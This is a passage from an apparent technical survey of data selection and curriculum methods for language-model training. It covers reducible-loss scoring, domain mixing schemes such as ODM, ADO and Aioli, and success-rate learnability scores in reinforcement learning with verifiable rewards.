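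A frozen reference model may also become a worse guide as the main model overtakes it. When the current loss is close to zero on most examples, the score is roughly the negative of the reference loss, so the scheduler selects examples with low reference loss, a method that performed very badly in the table. This could explain a result in *Bandit Guided Submodular Curriculum for Adaptive Subset Selection* (2025), where reducible loss gave reasonably good accuracy on image classification within a few epochs but then hardly improved and finished below competing methods. That study didn't test this explanation, and Mindermann and colleagues' own runs on CIFAR-10 show no such plateau.

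*Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (2025) also argues that a fixed reference model can bias the scores. Its method estimates the second term by in-context learning, putting held-out examples in the current model's prompt instead of training a separate model on them, so the estimate changes as the model trains. But training on a mislabelled example can again lower both terms, a problem Mindermann and colleagues avoided by freezing the reference model.

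In reinforcement learning, an older copy of the agent's own network can serve as the reference model. *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* scores a stored experience by its loss under the current network minus its loss under the older copy, and counts negative values as zero. The agent therefore replays mainly what it has become worse at. A learning-progress signal would take the same difference with the opposite sign. Prioritising by this reducible-loss score did better than prioritising by current loss in the combined results from four collections of tasks.

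### The same computing budget for everyone

Counting passes through the data leaves out the computation needed to score examples. On Clothing-1M, the method also reduced total computation, matching uniform sampling's best accuracy with 2.7 times fewer operations, including those used to train the reference model. In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) tested whether the method saves computation when pretraining a language model.

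They trained a BERT-style model with 120 million parameters on C4, a collection of web text, for budgets of 6, 12 and 24 hours. To make runs on different machines comparable, they measured training time as the number of steps multiplied by the time a step takes on one reference machine. They also decayed the learning rate fully within each budget. Models usually perform best only after this decay, so stopping a longer run early would have disadvantaged the baseline. The reducible-loss method's budget did not include the six hours spent training its reference model or the time needed to run that model once over the data.

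A separate 12-hour test did not count the time spent on selection, so every method took as many training steps as the baseline. Under this rule, reducible loss took about 5.3 times as long to run. The table gives average scores on GLUE, the language-understanding benchmark (higher is better), and validation loss from the separate test (lower is better).

| Selection | GLUE, 6 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | 12 hours, selection free | Validation loss, selection free |
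|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.3 | 77.8 | 2.21 |
| High current loss | 75.3 | 76.6 | 77.9 | 77.9 | 2.23 |
| Reducible loss | 75.7 | 76.5 | 77.8 | 77.2 | 2.19 |

Selecting data by reducible loss did worse than uniform sampling at every budget when the compute used for selection was counted, although the gap at the 24-hour budget is within the variation between runs. When that compute was not counted, the method lowered validation loss by 0.02 but still scored below uniform sampling on GLUE. The extra compute is therefore only part of the reason it failed here.

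Differences in the data may account for the rest. The image models trained on the same pictures dozens of times, so much of that training could be skipped, and a single wrong label could spoil an example. The C4 run covered less than one pass, and each example was a sequence of 128 tokens whose loss was averaged over easy and hard words. Kaddour and colleagues got no improvement in validation loss on two cleaner collections of text either.

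### Cheaper versions for language models

In *Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining*, Fan and Jaggi (2023) scored candidates with a small model of 82 million parameters instead of the large model. They trained the small model on separate data, saved it early and late in training, and subtracted each candidate's late loss from its early loss. Because the small model never trained on the candidates, its scores avoid the bias in prediction gain. They then trained a 124-million-parameter model, starting with the highest-scoring quarter or half of each domain and gradually moving on to the rest.

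Five of the six settings had a lower average validation loss than random sampling, though the best lowered it only from 3.810 to 3.794. Starting with the lowest-scoring text always made the loss worse. Both orders raised accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, but every model scored between 22.9 and 26.9 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options.

The scores are fixed in advance, so near-copies enter the training set together and keep their rank even after the model has learned one of them. Scores from different domains were also hard to compare. When Fan and Jaggi ranked all the text in one list, most top examples came from Wikipedia and general web pages, and the model got worse on arXiv papers, GitHub code and Stack Exchange. A separate approach to data mixing estimates reducible loss for whole domains.

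*Accelerating Large Language Model Pretraining via LFR Pedagogy* (Prakriya, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that uses no reference model. The method, Learn-Focus-Review, selects text by its perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. The model first trains on random text for 20,000 steps. The method then sorts the text into seven clusters, sets aside the four with the lowest perplexity and trains the model on the other three for 60,000 steps, with extra weight on their hardest parts. For the last 20,000 steps, the model trains on all the text again.

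This handles text the model has already learned, and the final phase matters because the model forgets. During the middle phase, perplexity on the dropped clusters rose above its level under random sampling. Prakriya and colleagues also report that a 300-million-parameter Llama model "forgot" 78.5 per cent of text blocks at least once, but they counted any rise in perplexity followed by a fall as forgetting, so the figure includes chance fluctuations.

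A version of Learn-Focus-Review for GPT-2 models drops individual blocks of text instead of clusters. With it, a model of 124 million parameters reached a perplexity of 19.8 on the WikiText-2 test set, compared with 23.3 for random sampling with the same number of steps. With 774 million parameters, the perplexities were 15.1 and 16.7. These gains are much larger than Fan and Jaggi's, but the two methods give code opposite priority. Fan and Jaggi's single list put most of GitHub and Stack Exchange in the lowest-scoring quarter, to be learned last, while Learn-Focus-Review classed them as the hardest material and concentrated on them. High perplexity also can't be used to tell hard text from noise.

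More recent selectors still have difficulty beating uniform sampling when the compute used for selection is counted. In *DAiSy*, Fan and Jaggi (2026) trained a 124-million-parameter model on web text and measured its loss on held-out benchmark questions. Uniform sampling reached 3.52 in 28.8 GPU-hours. With the same budget, MATES, which fine-tunes a separate BERT model to score documents, reached 3.57. *OPUS* (2026), which scores candidates by the update the optimiser would make, reached 3.63.

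Their own method takes little compute because it predicts a document's usefulness from a stored embedding, a list of numbers that represents the document's content. It learns to make these predictions from gradients that training already computes. A full run took 32.6 to 43.4 GPU-hours and reached 3.16 when the scheduler kept one candidate in 16.

Most of that improvement doesn't come from tracking what the model has learned. The method measures how useful data is for a chosen target, here training questions from the same benchmarks. Choosing data by a fixed score for similarity to those questions, which ignores the model's state, reached 3.19. When the target was ordinary web text spread evenly over topics, the method gave no gain, and the loss on general web text was 0.013 to 0.033 higher than with uniform sampling.

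Keeping the scorer up to date with the model mattered more when data was scarce. Fan and Jaggi restricted training to a set of 10 billion tokens, so that uniform sampling would repeat each document 3.36 times. A scorer that gave heavy weight to measurements from earlier in training kept choosing the same small set of documents, and the model overfitted at about 20 billion training tokens. The fixed similarity score had the same problem. Discounting old measurements by 10 per cent at each update gave the best balance between accuracy and adaptability.

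### Choosing the batch as a whole

To avoid near-copies, a scheduler has to value an example by what it adds to those already in the batch. Facility location, a standard objective named after the problem of placing warehouses near customers, does this with a similarity s(i, j) between examples:

F(S) = Σ_i max_{j∈S} s(i, j)

The score of a chosen set S is the sum, over every candidate i, of i's similarity to the closest example in S. Suppose the similarity is 1 between an example and itself or its copies, and 0 otherwise. In the batch with nine copies, the first copy adds 9 to the score, any further copy adds nothing, and each distinct example adds 1. A scheduler that always picks the example that adds the most therefore picks one copy and eight distinct examples.

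*PRISM* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures similarity between gradients, adjusted for the optimiser. Because gains in F diminish as examples are added, choosing one example at a time is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible value, apart from an error term. In four fine-tuning set-ups with models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, training on the chosen examples beat training on the whole candidate batch. However, the objective rewards a subset for representing the candidates, so the method would also choose examples from a large cluster of text that the model gains nothing from.

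Comparing gradients within a batch can bring back the bias in prediction gain. If ḡ is the average gradient of n candidates, the match between candidate i and the batch is

g_i · ḡ = ‖g_i‖²/n + (1/n) Σ_{j≠i} g_i · g_j

The first term measures how well the example matches itself, and it is large for noise. In *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue that this term is why such selectors fail to beat training on the full batch. They remove it by comparing each example only with the others. The corrected method beat full-batch training by 2.3 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 2.4 on Qwen2.5-7B, and it selected deliberately mislabelled examples at less than a fifth of the rate at which they occurred in the data.

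Duplicates can undo this correction. If a mislabelled example has eight other copies in the batch, their gradients equal its own, so the sum over the other examples still contains 8‖g_i‖²/n. Removing near-copies first would therefore also help a scheduler avoid noise.

Jiao and Xiong (2026), in *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, tested whether scoring texts separately overlooks effects that matter in practice. They assembled groups of 5,120 rephrased web texts with nearly the same average individual score, drawn from between one and 20 topic clusters. They then measured how much training on each group lowered a reference loss. The reduction in loss varied far more between groups than the average individual scores did.

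They also proved a limit on the gap between the average individual value and the value of the group:

gap ≤ ½βη²σ²

Here η is the step size, σ² is the variance of the gradients within the group and β bounds the curvature of the loss. For identical copies σ² is zero, so their average score is accurate. If the loss curves upwards, separate scores underestimate the value of diverse groups, because averaging the gradients partly cancels each example's overshoot. The bound scales with η², which supports Mindermann and colleagues' reasoning that one small step does little harm, but it doesn't cover the harm from choosing copies for many steps.

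Models trained on the groups with the highest measured value averaged 32.0 per cent on eight benchmarks, against 31.2 for groups chosen by individual scores and 30.9 for random groups. Nearly all the lead over individual scores came from one reading-comprehension test. The groups also barely differed in their individual scores, so selecting by those scores had little chance to help. A comparison of existing methods is more informative. The method that simply took the examples with the best gradient scores formed the least diverse groups and led to worse text generation than two methods that account for relations between examples.

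Other methods add a diversity term directly. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) selects a batch of prompts by the sum of their difficulty scores plus a weighted measure of diversity that also accounts for the previous batch. *The Long-Term Effects of Data Selection in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a method that looks further back by comparing candidates with a store of past examples. It also considers whether this is enough when a model is fine-tuned in several stages with different targets.

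Measuring the value of every group takes a lot of computing, but Jiao and Xiong found that gradient variance shows which groups most need measuring. When they measured only the 20 per cent of groups with the most varied gradients and used individual scores for the rest, they identified 75 per cent of the groups in the true top tenth. Measuring a random 20 per cent identified 20 per cent of them.

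## How well does loss decrease work for mixing pretraining data?

Most pretraining schedulers choose among whole domains instead of single documents. The Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes of text, has 22 domains, including GitHub code, Wikipedia and medical papers, so its data mixture is only 22 numbers. Albalak, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Data Mixing For Language Model Pre-Training*, preferred domains mainly because selecting individual examples is slow and takes a lot of computing, especially as models and datasets grow.

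Progress is also easier to measure on a domain. The scheduler can compare the loss on recent code with the loss on earlier code without extra computation. Each measurement usually comes from text the model hasn't trained on yet, which avoids the bias in prediction gain, and averaging over many passages removes most of the noise. Small domains are an exception if the run repeats them, because the loss can then fall as the model memorises the text.

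Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) suspect in *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* that many domains are too coarse for mixing methods to help much. They note that the mixing method DoReMi worked better on The Pile, which has 22 domains, than on a dataset with eight, although the two datasets also contained different text.

### Rewarding a high loss

Albalak and colleagues' scheduler, Online Data Mixing (ODM), is a version of the Exp3 bandit algorithm with one arm per domain and the domain's current training loss as the reward. It adds only 0.000007 per cent to the running time. Albalak and colleagues reason that when the loss is high, the model can gain much information from each word. But this reward is prediction error measured on a whole domain, so it includes the irreducible loss. Code is more predictable than prose, so its loss is low even when the model still has much to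 learn about it.

They trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens from The Pile. Its final validation perplexity was 4.8 per cent lower than with the domain weights recommended by The Pile's creators, and 2.4 per cent lower than with weights from DoReMi. DoReMi trains two small models before the main run and favours domains where the second model's loss stays furthest above the first's, in effect estimating reducible loss for whole domains. Its weights depended on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Weights calculated for a different tokenizer gave a slightly higher test perplexity than The Pile's own weights.

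GitHub was one of the three domains whose share fell most under ODM, and its share was still falling when training ended. ODM also had the highest test perplexity of the four mixtures on GitHub and three other domains.

ODM's overall gain may have come from a more even mixture instead of from the reward. Its final mixture was closer to uniform than The Pile's weights, and its headline result is an average that counts all 22 domains equally, which favours even mixtures. Albalak and colleagues did not compare ODM with uniform sampling. The algorithm also pushes the mixture towards uniform. It updates a domain's score only after drawing from that domain, and it divides the loss by the domain's probability, so a domain drawn half as often gets twice the reward for the same loss.

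Held, Paranjape and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility*, found another reason that ODM's published formula makes the mixture more uniform. The formula multiplies the scores by a factor that shrinks towards zero, so the mixture becomes uniform whatever the losses are. The released code omits this factor, and ODM's first author confirmed to them that the reported experiments used that code.

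### Fitting a curve to each domain

The curve that *Adaptive Data Optimization* (ADO) fits to the training loss of each domain k has this form:

L̂_k(n) = ε_k + β_k n^(−α_k)

Here n is the number of samples the model has processed from all domains together, and ε_k is the estimated irreducible loss. The other two numbers set the height of the curve (β_k) and how quickly it flattens out (α_k). The expected fall in loss per additional sample is the slope with its sign reversed:

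−dL̂_k/dn = α_k β_k n^(−α_k) / n = (1/n) α_k (L̂_k(n) − ε_k)

The factor 1/n is the same for every domain, so the ranking depends on α_k times the reducible loss. ODM ranks domains by L̂_k alone.

The scheduler starts fitting curves after 5,000 steps, ignoring the first 500 because the loss is unstable then. It refits every 1,000 steps, so each curve only has to be accurate a short distance ahead. In a 3.5-day run, the fitting took about 20 minutes. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) places ADO and ODM among the methods that typically add the least computation.

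Suppose the curves for web text and code give these scores:

| Domain | α | Estimated reducible loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.080 |
| Code | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.060 |
| Code, with its irreducible loss underestimated by 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.090 |

Web text should rank first, but an error of 0.10 in code's irreducible loss reverses the order. The same error on web text would raise its score only from 0.080 to 0.090. Code is more sensitive because its α is higher and an error of 0.10 is half of its reducible loss.

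The example keeps α fixed, which may make the error look worse than it is in practice. ADO fits all three numbers to the same curve, so a low estimate of ε tends to come with a low estimate of α. If α for code came out at 0.20 instead of 0.30, the score would be 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.060, which is correct. The fitted curve would have the same slope as the true curve now and separate from it only later. Using the slope for a short time is therefore safer for ADO than relying on ε itself.

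### From slopes to a mixture

ADO combines the slope with two other quantities to get a preferred share for each domain:

ρ_k ∝ μ_k λ_k α_k (L̂_k(n) − ε_k)

The prior, μ_k, is normally the domain's share of the collection's tokens. Without it, a tiny domain with a steep loss curve could dominate the mixture, and the model would repeatedly see the same few documents. Developers can also raise the prior for data that helps the model in ways the data's own loss doesn't measure. The ADO paper suggests this for code, which may improve reasoning in general.

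The credit score, λ_k, is proportional to the square root of the domain's recent share of the training data. It is meant to stop a domain from getting credit for progress that came from other domains. If two domains improve equally fast but one supplied 16 per cent of recent data and the other 1 per cent, the first gets four times as much credit.

The scheduler averages its preferences over time, which limits the harm from a badly fitted slope but also slows the response to a real change. The share it uses for each domain is one-tenth the current preferred share plus nine-tenths the average of all earlier preferred shares. If a domain's preferred share jumps from 10 to 30 per cent halfway through training and stays there, the share used rises to 12 per cent at once but reaches only about 21 per cent by the end.

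Finally, every domain gets at least about 1 per cent of the data, so none disappears and the scheduler always has new losses for refitting. Eight domains of The Pile each hold less than 1 per cent of its tokens, and this minimum raises their combined share from 3.4 per cent to about 8 per cent.

The credit score can make errors in the slopes worse, because it depends on the shares it helps to set. If the slopes stayed constant long enough for the shares to settle, each share would be proportional to its own square root times μ_k times the slope, and therefore to the square of the product of μ_k and the slope. With equal priors and the correct scores of 0.060 for code and 0.080 for the other domain, code would get 36 per cent of the data, compared with 43 per cent without the credit score. If code's score were mistakenly measured as 0.090, it would get 56 per cent with the credit score and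 53 per cent without it. The error therefore changes code's share by 20 percentage points with the credit score and by 10 without it.

### Misplaced credit and the learning-rate schedule

Suppose the loss on patents is falling fast because the model is learning technical vocabulary from scientific papers. The slope credits this progress to patents. If patents have made up little of the recent data, ADO's credit score reduces their share, but it doesn't credit the scientific papers instead. It would also reduce the share of patents if a few patents really were teaching the model a lot. The ADO paper describes the credit score as a simple heuristic and leaves interactions between domains for later work.

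*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) gives two reasons why such interactions should be common. In its theoretical model, domains share basic skills such as grammar and arithmetic but differ in their specialised skills. A language model can learn the basic skills from almost any mixture, so that progress can't be attributed to any single domain. The specialised skills compete for the language model's limited capacity, so giving more weight to one domain can raise the loss on another. A domain may then appear to have stopped improving because the scheduler gave more weight to a different one.

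The learning rate also affects the slopes, because lowering it towards the end of the run makes the loss fall faster for a while. ADO's curves don't include this effect, and in the published run they overestimated the final loss on every domain. If the learning-rate schedule changed every slope by the same factor, the mixture would stay the same. But if it multiplied web text's measured slope by 1.2 and code's by 1.8, their scores in the example would become 0.096 and 0.108, and code would again rank first.

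In the larger of the two ADO runs, GitHub's share fell quickly at first and then rose gradually towards the end. The model may have had more left to learn from code by then, or the falling learning rate may have made code's loss curve look steeper. The published results can't separate these explanations.

### ADO against the natural mixture

The ADO paper compares ADO with several fixed mixtures, using models with 124 million and 1.3 billion parameters trained on about 15 and 125 billion tokens from The Pile, respectively. One of the fixed mixtures is the natural mixture, which samples each domain in proportion to its number of tokens. According to the paper, very few earlier studies had tried this baseline. The table gives average accuracy on seven tests of reasoning and language understanding.

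| Mixture | 124 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile's recommended weights | 0.454 | Not tested |
| DoReMi | 0.455 | 0.575 |
| Uniform sampling | 0.457 | 0.557 |
| ODM | 0.461 | Not tested |
| Natural mixture | 0.463 | 0.585 |
| ADO | 0.470 | 0.590 |

ADO had the highest average at both sizes, but it led the natural mixture by only 0.7 and 0.5 percentage points. At the larger size, it beat the natural mixture on four of the seven tests and did worse on three. The results table has no margins of error, so chance could explain gaps this small. ADO's 3.3-point lead over uniform sampling at the larger size is much more convincing, but the natural mixture, which uses no progress signal, beat uniform sampling by 2.8 points.

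Uniform sampling did worse at the larger size probably because the run was long enough to repeat the small domains many times. The Enron emails, for example, make up about 0.1 per cent of The Pile's tokens, so uniform sampling draws from them about 45 times as often as the natural mixture does.

On The Pile's validation text, ADO had a slightly higher loss than the natural mixture, as expected, since the natural mixture trains on domains in the same proportions as that text. ADO had the lower loss on SlimPajama and FineWeb, which are more heavily filtered than The Pile. ADO's designers suggest that favouring learnable data may also favour high-quality data. A simpler explanation is that both collections consist largely of web text, and web pages made up the largest part of ADO's mixture.

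Results from the 124-million-parameter models also bear on the criticism that ODM neglects code. Validation loss on GitHub was 1.40 with ADO and 1.54 with ODM, so ODM's perplexity was about 15 per cent higher. This fits the argument about irreducible loss, but ADO's prior also gave GitHub a larger share from the start. GitHub makes up 12.3 per cent of the natural mixture, 7.6 per cent of The Pile's recommended weights and 4.5 per cent under uniform sampling. The comparison does not show how much of the difference came from the slopes.

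### Good orders that cost too much to find

ADO's designers argue that good schedules exist but are hard to find, though its small lead could also mean that no schedule would help much. They tested their claim on two small problems by checking whether some order of the training examples would beat a random one. One model was a logistic regression, a simple classifier, and the other was a small neural network that had to imitate another network. Each model saw every example once.

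Trying every order is impossible, since even ten examples can be ordered in 3.6 million ways. The program instead represented an order as a grid of numbers for how much of each example to use at each step. It adjusted these numbers by gradient descent to make the total loss on all the training examples as low as possible after every step, then rounded the result to a real order. In effect, the search measured how much each step improved the model on the whole dataset, which the signals for language models only estimate.

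In 50 repeats, the orders from the search did much better than random ones, even when the model started from new random parameters. But measuring the loss on N examples after each of N steps takes N² calculations, or a million for 1,000 examples, and the search had to do this hundreds of times. For the neural network, the search was still finding improvements after 1,000 rounds. Random order can therefore be far from the best on small problems, but we don't know how much a better order would help a language model, whose data contain many passages that teach similar things.

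### Measuring the effects between domains

In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared uniform sampling with five earlier methods for choosing a mixture. They trained 160-million-parameter models on six combinations of SlimPajama domains. The table shows each method's average test perplexity minus that of uniform sampling, so a negative number is an improvement.

| Method | Best result | Worst result | Combinations on which it beat uniform sampling |
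|---|---|---|---|
| Searching over fixed mixtures | −0.65 | +0.49 | 4 of 6 |
| Data Mixing Laws | −0.64 | +1.64 | 4 of 6 |
| Skill-It | −0.73 | +0.55 | 5 of 6 |
| DoReMi | −0.39 | +6.90 | 3 of 6 |
| DoGE | −0.68 | +1.84 | 1 of 6 |
| Aioli | −0.44 | −0.20 | 6 of 6 |

Every earlier method in the test did worse than uniform sampling at least once. The largest gap was 6.9 points, for DoReMi on a combination of web pages, GitHub and Wikipedia. The test didn't include ODM or ADO, so it doesn't directly show that either would fail. It also gave each domain equal weight in the score, which favors uniform sampling.

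Chen and colleagues traced the failures to wrong estimates of how domains affect each other. They describe one round of training with

L_i(t+1) = L_i(t) − Σ_j A_ij p_j

where p_j is the share of domain j and A_ij is how much training on j lowers the validation loss on i. This formula fitted their measurements well, explaining about 95 per cent of the variation. The earlier methods that adjust the mixture during training differ mainly in how they estimate A. DoReMi sets all effects between different domains to zero, and Chen and colleagues point out that ADO does the same.

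Suppose a round of training only on web text would lower the loss by 0.020 on web text and 0.010 on code, while a round only on code would lower the loss by 0.025 on code and leave it unchanged on web text. A scheduler that ignores effects between domains would favour code, because 0.025 is more than 0.020. If both domains matter equally, web text is the better choice, because it lowers the two losses by a total of 0.030, compared with 0.025 for code.

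Aioli measures these effects during the main run. It uses part of each round for short stretches of training that concentrate on one domain at a time, in shuffled order. After each stretch, it records the change in validation loss on every domain. It uses these changes to estimate A, then increases the shares of the domains that lower the total loss most. This direct measurement was more reliable than the earlier estimates and improved on uniform sampling by an average of 0.27 points. However, several methods beat Aioli on individual combinations, and repeatedly testing every domain takes extra computing.

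*AC-ODM* (2025) describes a successor to ODM whose reward depends on how well the gradients of different domains align, so the reward for a domain can reflect how much training on it helps with the others.

### Larger tests since 2024

Held and colleagues ran the broadest of the later comparisons. They trained models with 550 million to 4.1 billion parameters on Dolma, a collection of 2.1 trillion tokens, and tested nine ways of mixing it, including two versions of ODM and three of DoReMi. They measured how much probability each model gave to the correct answers in tests of coding, mathematics, translation, reasoning and general knowledge. UniMax did best. It uses only the size of each source, and spreads the data as evenly as possible without repeating any source more than a set number of times.

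UniMax did best both when data was plentiful and when Held and colleagues simulated a run of 1.6 trillion tokens, long enough to repeat many sources. Other mixtures close to uniform did well in the first setting and badly in the second, while mixtures close to the sources' natural proportions did the opposite. Dolma has about 5 billion tokens of books, so giving books 5 per cent of the longer run would mean going through them 16 times. A method's success on a short run is therefore weak evidence that it will work on a long one. The comparison didn't include ADO.

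A second comparison, *DataFlex* (2026), found mixed results for ODM. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on 6 billion tokens scored 26.0 per cent on MMLU with ODM and 25.2 with the natural mixture. Both scores are close to guessing, and overall loss was higher with ODM, at 3.47 against 3.41. The ordering was the same for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With 30 billion tokens, the natural mixture was no longer the best on any domain, so ODM or DoReMi may help more in longer runs.

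Outside evidence for ADO at larger scale is limited. In *Mixtera*, Böther, Yao and colleagues (2025) built ADO into their own data-loading system and trained models with 1.6 and 3.6 billion parameters. ADO scored higher than the default fixed mixture on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text. HellaSwag was also the test on which ADO had its largest lead over the natural mixture in the original 1.3-billion-parameter run. The replication therefore supports ADO's lead on HellaSwag, but not its small lead on the average.

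Liu and colleagues concluded in their survey that most optimised mixtures perform only slightly better than uniform sampling, or worse than it. They based this on the ADO and Aioli studies, so it isn't independent evidence. They also noted that published comparisons use different models, sizes and amounts of data.

The methods differ in which domains they train on more. ODM favours domains with a high loss, while ADO favours those where the loss is falling fast. Velocitune, a method for continued pretraining that Liu and colleagues describe, favours domains that are behind schedule. It predicts a final loss for each domain and calculates what fraction of the expected decrease remains. If the loss started at 6 and should end at 2, a current loss of 3 means that a quarter remains.

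Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, got large gains by favouring domains with a low loss. Their method, LARE, keeps the data mixture fixed and changes how strongly each domain's loss counts in the training step, with a weight proportional to

1/√(loss)

They argue that high-loss domains produce noisier gradients, and that this weight should offset the noise. In an experiment with general knowledge and mathematics, the loss on mathematics ended up counting 2.4 times as much as the loss on general knowledge.

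They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 240 billion tokens, of which one-sixteenth was mathematics and one-sixteenth code. LARE raised the average score on five tests by 7.8 points over training on the same data without weights. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 29.7 to 46.8 per cent. Four of the tests measured mathematics or code, which made up little of the data, so giving them more weight was likely to help. But the score on the fifth test, MMLU, also rose, from 34.1 to 35.0. In this setting, a scheduler that treated low loss as a sign that the model had little left to learn would have shifted the weights in the wrong direction.

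Other developers choose the mixture before the main run. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (Shukor, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) trained language models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters on many mixtures. It fitted a formula that predicts the loss from the model's size, the amount of data and the share of each domain, then tested the formula on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The average error was about 0.3 per cent for C4 web text and between 1.2 and 2.5 per cent for GitHub, depending on the version of the formula. Unlike ADO's curves, the formula can account for how one domain's share affects the loss on another.

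The small models together took about four times as much computing as the 7-billion-parameter model, although Shukor and colleagues found that fewer mixtures would have been enough. ADO's designers had been sceptical of this approach because predictions from only a few small models varied widely, but they too found that predictions improved with more models. A developer can reuse the fitted formula for several large models, which spreads the extra computing across them. Mayee Chen, who co-led the work on Aioli, went on to develop a data-mixing framework with Lo and colleagues in *Olmix* (2026), and they tested it at scale for the language model Olmo 3.

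## Can success rates stand in for learning progress in reinforcement learning?

In pretraining, the data contain the correct next word, so a scheduler can track the model's loss on it. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), now a standard way to improve a model's mathematics and coding, the model writes its own solutions to problems with checkable answers. A program gives each solution a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training makes the rewarded solutions more likely. Most schedulers for RLVR rely on the success rate, p, which is the fraction of the model's solutions to a problem that earn a reward of 1. The learnability score, p(1 − p), is meant to predict which problems the model will improve on.

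### Why a group needs both successes and failures

A widely used training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples several attempts at the same problem and compares them. An attempt with reward r_i gets the advantage

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / s

where r̄ is the mean reward in the group and s is the standard deviation. The update raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58.

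If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the rewards produce no update. The same happens if all eight succeed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model therefore learns least from the problems it most needs to learn.

Problems that a model fails on every attempt are common. In *SPEED-RL*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2025) had two models make 50 attempts at each of 1,000 problems from DAPO-17k, a mathematics dataset. The 7-billion-parameter model never solved 25.8 per cent of the problems, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model never solved about 34 per cent.

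### Two scores from one variance

The learnability score is the variance of the reward. A reward r that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has mean p. Since 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, r² always equals r, so its mean is also p. Hence

Var(r) = E[r²] − (E[r])² = p − p² = p(1 − p)

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, also interpret the score as expected improvement. The agent has a success to learn from with probability p, and it can improve by at most 1 − p, so they multiply the two. But the formula doesn't include how much of that possible improvement a success produces. They cite a proof that choosing the highest score maximises expected improvement at each step, but the proof covers only two simple learning settings.

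Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning*, use the average absolute advantage instead. A success has an advantage of (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) and a failure −p/√(p(1 − p)), so the average size is

E|A| = 2p(1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = 2√(p(1 − p))

This is twice the standard deviation of the reward. It ranks single problems in the same order as the learnability score but falls more slowly as p moves away from one half. At p = 0.10, it is at 60 per cent of its maximum, while the learnability score is at 36 per cent. The formula assumes a large group of attempts. With eight attempts at p = 0.02, it gives 0.28, but the true average is about 0.10 because most groups contain no successes.

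Chen, Lu and colleagues chose this quantity because they wanted data that cause large updates, and the length of the gradient grows with the size of the advantage. Gradient prediction gain has the same rationale, and it favours noise because a large update is not always useful.

### High scores without improvement, and low scores with it

Suppose some four-choice questions refer to a diagram that the model cannot see. The model can only guess, so its success rate p is 0.25 and the score, p(1 − p), is 0.1875. If each question is new, so the model can't memorise answers, the score stays at 0.1875 however long training lasts. A problem that the model could learn but currently solves one time in ten scores 0.09, less than half as much. The guesses also keep producing updates, because about nine in ten groups of eight guesses contain both right and wrong answers.

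A mislabelled problem can be worse. Suppose the model answers correctly 60 per cent of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 30 per cent of the time, and the answer key lists that wrong answer as correct. The measured success rate is 0.30 and the score is 0.21, and training rewards the wrong answer. As the model gives that answer more often, the score rises to 0.25 and then falls, just as it would if the model were mastering the problem. A wrong key that matches none of the model's answers does less harm, because every attempt fails and the problem only wastes computation.

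The score also misses problems at the edge of the model's ability. At p = 0.02, eight attempts all fail 85 per cent of the time, and the problem then gets the same score as an impossible one. If one attempt succeeds, the measured success rate is 0.125 and the score is 0.11, more than five times its true value of 0.02. Even 64 attempts would all fail 27 per cent of the time.

In reinforcement learning with games, a low success rate may only mean that the agent is pursuing another reward. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) uses the learnability score to choose levels based on the survival game Craftax. The game also rewards actions such as eating, and an agent can collect these rewards while ignoring the level's goal. Its success rate is then low, which makes the level look too hard. The researchers therefore added a bonus for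 reaching the goal, worth at least twice the agent's recent average return in the full game.

### Regret estimates that didn't find learnable levels

The best evidence for the learnability score comes from agents that navigate mazes. Many methods aim to choose training levels with high regret, the gap between the best possible result on a level and the agent's own. Computing regret requires an optimal agent, so these methods estimate regret from the agent's value function, which forecasts the reward the agent will collect. The MaxMC estimate subtracts this forecast from the best result the agent has had on the level. The positive value loss estimate averages the amounts by which results exceed the forecast.

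Rutherford and colleagues checked both estimates in JaxNav, a simulation in which a robot steers towards a goal using laser range readings. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1. MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated only slightly with the success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that levels the robot had already mastered often scored as high as learnable ones. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the robot forecasts badly because it sees only a small part of its surroundings.

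They also examined the levels that two existing methods had stored for training. Prioritized Level Replay keeps random levels with high scores, and ACCEL also makes small changes to them. The table shows averages over training.

| Levels | Learnability score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | 69% |
| Prioritized Level Replay with positive value loss | 0.01 | 85% |
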